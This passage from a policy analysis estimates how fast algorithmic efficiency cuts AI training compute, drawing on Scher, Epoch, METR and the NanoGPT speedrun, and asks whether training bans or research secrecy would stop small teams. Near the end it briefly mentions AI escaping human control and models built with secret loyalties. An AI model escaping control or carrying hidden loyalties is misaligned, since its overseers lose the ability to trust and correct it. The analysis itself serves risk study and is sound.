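| 10^28 FLOP | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 17.8 | 10.7 | 5.8 |

Plan A's schedule runs to 2040, a little over 13 years away. Academic hardware stays below the dangerous level for that long only if the dangerous system would need far more compute than today's models and regulators also slow algorithmic progress to about half speed. They would have to start slowing it now, but the scenario's deal comes in 2029. The plan would also put most university clusters under inspection, so the remaining danger would come from the few that inspectors missed.

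The two possible interpretations of Anthropic's disclosure lead to very different timelines. If forecasters had overestimated the compute behind every frontier model by a factor of four, the window would be about a year shorter at *a* = 3. If algorithms are instead improving tenfold a year, the wait for a system that needs 10^28 FLOP today falls from 7.5 years to 4.1, and academic hardware could train it in early 2031, about a year after Plan A's supervised training resumes.

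## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Published estimates of *a*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, run from about 2.5 to 60. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

To estimate *a*, a researcher needs to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies mostly keep their training compute secret, and capability is hard to track over several years because new models soon get nearly full marks on most tests. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways of working with incomplete data. Some researchers pick a level of capability, plot the models that reach it with the least training compute, and read the rate from the slope. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and date. This makes better use of scarce data, but the estimates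 can be badly wrong if the assumed relationship is false.

### Early estimates from images and text

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the statistical approach to image recognition. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet every nine months, a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet.

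The usual estimate for language models, that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate the compute needed to predict text equally well in two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. That compute halved about every eight months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year.

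The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. A later calculation with updated data left the central figure at 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The statistical model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. According to the Epoch AI review, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

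Measuring progress by text prediction also leaves out improvements from the second stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reproduces figures for three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss was almost identical, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An estimate based only on pretraining loss would show almost no progress between them.

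### Putting many tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of saturated tests by combining 38 tests into a single scale. The scale, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models, measures both the capability of models and the difficulty of tests. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65, even though few tests are useful for comparing both.

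They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k).

Finding k required models that differed in compute but not in method. Meta's Llama models come in families of several sizes, each trained with one recipe, and three of these families gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

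The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of fourfold a year. Using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, because additional compute raised capability less in that family and the formula attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 2.7-fold a year when they estimated k from every model with known compute, but they think this method is biased downwards because newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms. They got ninefold a year when they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability.

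As a check, they also measured the decline directly by finding the first model in each of ten narrow bands of capability and following later models that matched it with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They put this result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that month to a year would give a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

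### Scher's catch-up estimate

Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, mainly used the direct approach. He took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database, corrected several that looked wrong and left out the least certain ones. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests.

Scher set a threshold at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time and used the slope to calculate how much the required compute fell each year.

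| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

Scher averaged the logarithms of the slopes, giving the most weight to the thresholds he trusted most and none to those with only two record-setters. This weighted mean is 1.76 powers of ten a year, so the required compute falls 57-fold a year, halving every two months. This is the "60×" in the title of MIRI's summary. The median slope is 16-fold a year, a halving every 2.9 months.

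Most of the gap between the two results comes from the threshold at 45. Without it, the weighted mean drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Grok 3 set the first record at that threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe as a steady rate. The median is the safer summary because a single extreme slope barely affects it.

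As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a next-generation model released seven and a half months later, performed better and took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to 47-fold a year.

He forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200. This was lower than his weighted mean because he also considered older studies. His earlier estimate was threefold, which he later decided was too low because it covered only pretraining.

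### The objections and Scher's replies

Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models' scores can therefore rise more than their ability to do real work. The index also relies heavily on recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Both problems make newer models look more efficient than they are.

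Scher accepts these limitations but thinks it reasonable to judge models by the tasks people now care about. That approach suits someone who wants to know what a useful model will cost next year. Someone setting a legal threshold needs to know the cost of a fixed capability, which Scher agrees is a different question.

Another problem is that reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they need less training for a given score but cost more to use. In Scher's own comparison, this higher cost of use offset some of the newer Alibaba model's 11-fold saving in training. The newer model generated about 60 million tokens (short pieces of text) to complete the index, and the older one generated 8.5 million. At the prices Scher considered most realistic, running the index cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one.

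Scher replies that using a model is cheap compared with the budgets of many dangerous groups. He cites experiments in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. One critic agreed that such costs wouldn't matter if today's short tasks were already catastrophic, but pointed out that they aren't. The cost of use could matter a lot on longer and harder tasks. This is a sound objection to treating training compute as the whole cost, though a ban on training would still have to deal with the fall in the compute needed for training.

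The same critic thought the spread of the slopes showed that the method was unreliable, because small choices about the data produced anything from almost no progress to absurdly fast progress. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from it, and said that was why his forecast interval was so wide. He added that the main method of Ho, Denain and colleagues relies on even fewer models. The critic had also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were producing the high rates. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim.

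By the end of the exchange, Scher and the critic disagreed much less than the headline figures suggest. Each forecast how little compute a model would need by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher's central guess was a twentyfold reduction, and the critic's was about 13-fold. The critic expected the index to overstate real progress but agreed that threefold was too low.

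### Why catching up can be faster than leading

Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from the record of past models. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because researchers have to work out how much of the leaders' improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. That requires estimating how well old methods would have worked at a scale nobody tried.

The two rates can differ because followers know that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of catch-up progress usually count only the smaller model's compute, not the larger one's. Scher considers this fair, since followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. A team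 trying to reach a capability first has no stronger model to learn from.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the compute used to train the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

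The models that used the least compute improved faster. For a low fixed score that a model first reached in January 2023, the smallest amount of compute used by any major developer fell 50-fold over the next 2.2 years, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year, which matches Scher's weighted mean.

Some of that speed may be a statistical effect of always choosing the cheapest model. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. If efficiency varied this much around an average that never improved, and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of ten models would need about a ninth as much compute as a typical one, and the best of 100 about a 38th. A researcher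 who tracked the cheapest model would then see a steep fall in cost as companies released more models, even though the average efficiency stayed the same.

The cheapest model still matters to a regulator because a small team could copy it. But this kind of saving slows once developers have tried many recipes, so a planner shouldn't expect it to continue at the same rate for years.

Another one-off saving in compute comes from starting with an inefficient model. If the first system to reach a dangerous capability takes 5×10^26 FLOP, an efficient competitor might match it within weeks on 10^26. A planner who starts from the first figure should expect a rapid early fall, but assuming a 60-fold yearly rate from the second figure may count the same saving twice. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that measured gains also depend on the scale of training.

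### What Anthropic's disclosure adds

The best recent evidence from inside a leading company is the disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On the same day, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without training any model on more than 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

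This seems to contradict the finding of Mertens and colleagues that compute drives the frontier. Their data end in March 2025, which explains part of the difference. Their choice of GPT-4.5 as the frontier model also matters, because OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pretraining. Anthropic's index rates GPT-4.5 at 137, below the 142.5 of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1, even though o1 had a worse pretraining loss. If they had used o1 instead, they would probably have attributed more of the progress to better methods.

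Ho, Denain and colleagues' results fall between the two accounts. On their scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 a year at constant compute. By those figures, better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement even before 2026.

Anthropic has not published enough for us to calculate a rate. An upper limit of 10^26 doesn't show how much compute each model took, or how much an equally capable model would have taken a year earlier. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though the company can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, its methods may be well ahead of those a small team could copy.

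The evidence that progress sped up in 2026 is mixed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year. Scores on a broad index of capabilities had not accelerated nearly as much. A planner who extrapolated from the loss alone would expect much faster progress than the models have so far shown in use.

### The price of using a model

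The price of an AI service depends on the cost of running a model that somebody has already trained, on competition between providers, and on their profit margins. It does not measure the cost of building a model, though people often cite falling prices as evidence that dangerous capabilities are getting cheaper to build.

Gundlach and colleagues collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a test. Their largest sample, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. Using the models that offered the best score for their price, they estimated that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

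To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looks at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep profit margins low. After adjusting for the falling cost of hardware, it finds that prices for these models fell about threefold a year. The average hides large differences, with prices falling 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For software engineering, the data covered only 19 models, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no progress at all.

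Estimates of how fast the cost falls depend heavily on whether a researcher counts the price per token or per completed test. Using his method, Scher found that the price per token falls about 82-fold a year. He prefers the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues because newer models write many more tokens for the same task. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

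In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed a similar figure to model how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. He combined the work of Gundlach and colleagues with three training-based estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He found that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. In his model, this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips than all the other inputs combined.

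The slower fall in the cost of use is compatible with a faster fall in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, which rises with the square root of training compute. A threefold fall in the compute needed to run a model then corresponds to a ninefold fall in the compute needed to train it. The ninefold figure is only a rough check, and it may be too high because developers often train small models for longer than the rule assumes. But it is close to the middle of the direct estimates.

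### The range a planner should use

The table separates the cost of training from the cost of use and gives each estimate as a yearly factor.

| Estimate | What stayed fixed | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | | | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, methods shared by all developers | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 | |
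| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest model | Low MMLU-Pro score | 6 (major developers), 60 (all) | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Combined scale of 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct method | Band on the same scale | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, past data | Index of ten tests | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | |
| Scher, forecast | Index of ten tests | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI review, best guess | General capability | 10 | 2–50 |
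| **Cost of use** | | | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price | Test score | 5–10 | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | Test score | 3 | |
| Tadepalli, mainly computing for use | Test score or other fixed task | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, cost | Test score | 13 | |

Tenfold a year is a reasonable central value for catch-up progress in training. It is the Epoch AI reviewer's best guess after allowing for all stages of training, and the median of the direct method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scher's critic forecasts a similar rate, 13-fold. Threefold is a sensible lower value for planning because the older estimates leave out both the second stage of training and learning from stronger models, although a slower rate is possible.

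The upper value should depend on how far ahead the planner is looking. For the next year, 50-fold is worth preparing for, because efficient developers sometimes match a wasteful first model very quickly. Over several years, even 20-fold a year is a strong assumption. At 60-fold a year, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about five minutes on a single H100 after five years. Even tenfold a year would imply a nearly millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The Epoch AI reviewer finds this hard to explain by changes in model design alone and suspects that better training data accounts for much of it.

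A planner working over several years should therefore use *a* = 10, and test any policy at 3 and 20. Even a 50-fold rate would shorten the $1 million team's wait for the $100 million capability only from 1.4 years to about 1.1. The rate matters more for a compute limit. After two years, a regulator would have to cut the limit to 1/9 of its starting value if *a* is 3, and to 1/400 if *a* is 20.

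## Whether cheaper training reaches teams with little compute, and whether a ban would stop it

The calculations so far use the same value of *a* for every developer, but some methods save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. A rate estimated from the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly the compute required by a small team falls.

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. This gain is the same at every size if the new method is scale-independent, but a scale-dependent method might have a gain of 2 in a toy model and 100 at the frontier.

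### Gains that grow with scale

The largest known example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network) in 2017 and 2018. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to predict text at an undemanding level, and 29 times less at a harder level. Extending the trend gives an efficiency gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute, and 352 times at the 2023 level of 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

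In 2022 developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and the amount of training data. This change, known as Chinchilla scaling, made little difference in small runs but cut the compute needed at the 2023 level by a factor of 3.7. The remaining changes in the tally contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improve in a decade.

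Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses this work to ask how fast efficiency improved for someone who never increased their compute. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 13 months. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain was 21,400-fold, a doubling every seven months. (The current version of the paper has somewhat lower estimates than the ones Forethought used.)

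Most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time move to transformers. Extrapolation from Forethought's figures for smaller runs suggests that this move gave about a 60-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else over eight years, or roughly 12 percent a year.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split with nanoGPT, a compact program for training models like GPT-2. Three methods that help at every size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods the researchers expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. In a newsletter article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, contrasts the 3.5-fold gain with the 10- to 50-fold gains that scale-dependent methods can bring in large runs.

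All these experiments used small models and measured only text prediction. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better in large models, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it, but found no conclusive evidence.

### What this does to a small team's timetable

These findings are less of an obstacle to a small team than they seem, because a small team can now afford a lot of compute. At November 2026 rental prices, 10^18 FLOP costs about a dollar, and the paper's 2023 level costs about $14,000. The team with $1 million in the earlier examples can train with about 10^24 FLOP, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 and enough to get the main benefits of both the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

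The saving also depends on the capability the team wants to match, not on the team's budget. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 for a model that used to take 10^22 FLOP, and by a factor of 20 for one that used to take 10^26. Anyone who knows the method can now match the larger model with 5×10^24 FLOP. A scale-dependent discovery can therefore bring an advanced capability within a small team's reach faster than it brings a modest one.

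A team that already uses transformers to pursue a fixed target gains nothing from the part of measured progress that came from making transformers larger. *On the Origin* gives the example of developers who add one improvement to the transformer and then only scale up. Their efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

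In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have cut training compute less than tenfold since 2018, an efficiency gain of about 30 percent a year. The table shows how long the $1 million team would wait for a $100 million capability at several rates of algorithmic progress, if chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

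| Source of algorithmic progress | a | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate from text prediction | 3 | 3.2 |
| Fixed 10^18 FLOP, including the transformer | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Learning algorithms since 2018, Byrnes's estimate | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Fixed 10^18 FLOP, without the transformer | 1.12 | 10 |
| None (chips alone improve) | 1 | 13.7 |

The estimates of longer waits leave out gains from better training data and from learning from stronger models. These gains probably explain much of why direct comparisons of successive models find a fall of about tenfold a year. Byrnes roughly divides the nearly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code tuned for particular chips.

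OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while Karpathy used carefully selected educational pages. A team with little compute can use a collection like Karpathy's too. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps in small training runs but becomes counterproductive in very large ones. A planner can therefore still reasonably assume *a* = 10 as long as small teams keep getting strong models and good data. If they stop getting them, the lower rates in the table become more plausible.

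### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest public record of what small groups can achieve. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100s until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text.

| Date | Record | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Known techniques and a new optimiser, Muon |
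| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | New attention methods, faster code, better optimisers |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Lower-precision arithmetic, a large table of word sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints looked up in the training text |

Training time has fallen about 400-fold in 29 months. At November 2026 rental prices, the original run would cost about $10 and the latest about two cents.

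METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from applying published work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen techniques already in use when progress stalled near three minutes in early 2025.

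After that, a third of the records came from original ideas. Some of these inventions also work at much larger scale. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, came out of the contest in its first months, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. METR expects that tricks that help only small models will not spread to larger ones.

The latest record illustrates why a fixed loss can be a poor measure of a fixed capability. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, used idle processors to build a table of which words follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the overall gain came from ordinary text and stock phrases. Better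 recall of phrases makes text easier to predict, but it is weak evidence that dangerous skills such as planning a cyberattack now take less compute to train.

Many earlier records also came from getting the chips to do the same arithmetic faster. According to two analyses METR cites, FLOP efficiency has grown only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2. Both kinds of improvement save money for a team that rents chips by the hour, but only reducing the arithmetic lets it achieve more within a legal limit counted in FLOP.

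The research was cheap. In a July 2026 study, METR estimated that all the contestants up to April had spent a combined 1,650 hours or so, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Two of the most prolific had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The estimate leaves out the work of the researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

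### What AI agents add per dollar

In its July study, METR also tested whether AI agents could do this work. It estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to make training 1 percent faster. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for model use and chips, and let them improve a record from March. It calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would achieve the same speedup as the agent and below which the agent is better value.

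GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best models were Opus 4.8, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with $2,300. METR estimates that a 1 percent speedup costs $2,500 in human work, so Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3 percent when it reached its horizon, and it finished at only about 1.5 percent. Much of this gain came from adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of the speedup. The horizon is also sensitive to the estimate of human costs. If the estimate were $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120.

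Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used chips inefficiently. The same problem appears in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which covers a separate track where contestants minimise the number of training steps. Two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $22,000 at H100 rental rates, to lower the human record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

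Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* measures how much of the gap to the current human record each model closes on the same track. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent, Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent and Fable 5 closed 82 percent. METR's figures for older models are therefore probably too low for the agents a team could use in December 2026. A ban on training wouldn't necessarily remove this help, since MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models.

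### Starting from someone else's model

A team can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on examples of the task it cares about.

The cost of further training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Vergnes spent $998 to train a model on about 65 billion tokens. At the same rate, training the finished model on another 100 million tokens would cost about $1.50. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which would cost about $4.5 million at current H100 rents. The $1 million team couldn't pay for that, but the model's parameters are public, and training it further with 1 percent of the original compute would cost about $45,000.

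If an open-weight model comes close to a dangerous capability, the earlier formula for the team's wait no longer applies. Suppose adding the missing skill takes 1 percent of the compute used to train the $100 million model. The team can then afford it on the day someone publishes the parameters, instead of 3.2 years later. But further training can't add every skill cheaply, and a weak base model might lack the general ability that a dangerous task requires.

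Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, and often its reasoning, not its parameters. The stronger model's developer has already done the training needed to produce good answers, so a model learns far more from these examples than from the same amount of ordinary web text. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality gets cheaper each year.

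If a ban stopped the leaders, distillation could still spread their best models' capabilities, but it would be a less reliable way to surpass those models. Inspectors would also find distillation hard to prevent. Under MIRI's draft, a team could use up to 10^22 FLOP for further training without approval, about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### What would continue under a ban

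A ban on large training runs would affect each source of progress differently.

| Source of progress | What it requires | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that pay off mainly at large scale | Ideas, then tests at increasing scale | Slower |
| Rules for scaling up, such as Chinchilla | Many large runs | Mostly stops |
| Faster code and lower-precision arithmetic | Engineering and a few chips | Continues, up to a ceiling |
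| Better training data | Labour and existing models | Continues |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model | Continues until it catches up with existing models |
| A different kind of learning algorithm | Mostly ideas | Continues unless governments restrict research |

Byrnes explains that engineering gains have a ceiling because a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity and the numbers inside a model can't be shorter than one bit.

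*On the Origin* suggests that limits on compute would slow discovery itself, because researchers can't see the value of some methods until they test them in large runs. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would last longer than MIRI assumes, which weakens the case for also restricting research. Sanderson and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that because gains are available at every scale, hardware controls are insufficient unless governments also monitor and perhaps guide algorithmic research.

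The two conclusions are compatible if a cap delays progress without stopping it. A 3.5-fold gain would close a little over a quarter of the hundredfold gap between MIRI's cap and a 10^26 FLOP model, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Scale-dependent methods may also be easier to find than supporters of a cap suggest. By Forethought's figures, the transformer already had a 28-fold advantage over the LSTM at 10^17 FLOP, which costs about ten cents today. A researcher under MIRI's ban could easily notice a similar advantage, although the ban would make it harder to confirm how well the method worked at full scale. Chinchilla scaling is the better example of a method that a ban would have blocked, because finding it took many expensive runs.

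Tom Davidson makes a similar objection to Josephson's argument. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal which methods benefit from scale. MIRI's draft would put clusters of that size under inspection, so on Josephson's account the draft would slow this research considerably. A small team could still make the kind of discoveries that the speedrun rewards. Even the original 45-minute run used less than 10^19 FLOP, under a thousandth of the draft's monitoring level.

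Plan A, by contrast, would let the compute ceiling rise while trying to hold algorithms back. Forethought thinks this would be difficult because improvements that depend on scale are easier to notice in larger training runs. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so nobody could have kept the transformer design hidden for long. One commenter guesses that a version of Plan A that restricts chips instead of algorithms might gain 15 to 30 years.

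### Whether a far more efficient algorithm exists

All of this concerns improvements to language models, which Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace eventually. He thinks the new kind wouldn't depend on training data for its capabilities, and that an efficient version would need very little compute to learn from scratch and reach general human ability. If he is right, a small team with the right idea could build such a system without waiting for training costs to fall.

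Byrnes's reading of the past supports this only indirectly. He thinks researchers working within one approach quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and the modest gains since the transformer fit that view. If so, large savings would have to come from a new approach, and he expects such a change to be sudden. He admits that the comparison with language models isn't strong evidence.

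In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, another reader defends the plan's low estimate of this risk by saying that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on compute. *On the Origin* gives a similar figure, 88 percent, but only for language models up to 2023. The figure shows that the biggest known improvement needed scale to reach its full value, which is a reason to doubt that the next one will run on a desktop computer. But 72 percent of the measured progress came from a single design change, so an average is a poor guide to the next such change.

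Nobody has demonstrated an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, and there is no past rate for forecasting when one might arrive. A planner can reasonably treat it as a separate risk that a compute limit wouldn't control, instead of adding it to *a*.

### Restricting research or publishing it

A commenter on the same announcement wants governments to prepare for this risk by restricting research, with the aim of slowing everyone down. Governments would limit advanced knowledge of AI to researchers with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories. The commenter argues that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave away their discoveries, and cites Google's publication of the transformer.

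Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research. A METR employee argues for this from experience in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR investigated the risk of AI escaping human control, it had to justify each question to the companies in advance and wait months for them to decide what it could share. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors without seeing the blueprints.

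If all research were public, outsiders could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies could check whether a developer was following the rules. A company would also find it harder to build secret loyalties into its models. But according to the post, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

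Publishing research also helps small teams. If the leaders' secret methods are ten times as efficient as the public ones, publishing them would let the $1 million team afford a given capability 1.6 years sooner at *a* = 3. Restrictions that halved the speed of algorithmic progress would lengthen the team's wait for the $100 million capability from 3.2 years to 5.2. Published research is less dangerous if most progress needs large amounts of compute, since inspectors can still control the chips. But if Byrnes is right about an algorithm that needs little compute, publishing it could give a small team nearly everything it needs.

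The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims. It was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them and could reduce these harms.

Lukas Finnveden asked the commenter what would happen once mutual inspection had given both governments an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence. Each could run it secretly, with far more chips than any private group. The deal would then last only if both governments feared losing control so much that each would refuse to use the method, even knowing that the other might. Finnveden thinks this would take much stronger conviction than agreeing to the deal.

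The commenter answered that it would be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to have it, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent. The commenter thought secrecy would help mainly by delaying the discovery. Secrecy would also keep the method from small teams for a while, but if the method needed little compute, chip controls wouldn't stop another group from rediscovering it.

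## Whether danger lies in an absolute level or in the gap to defenders

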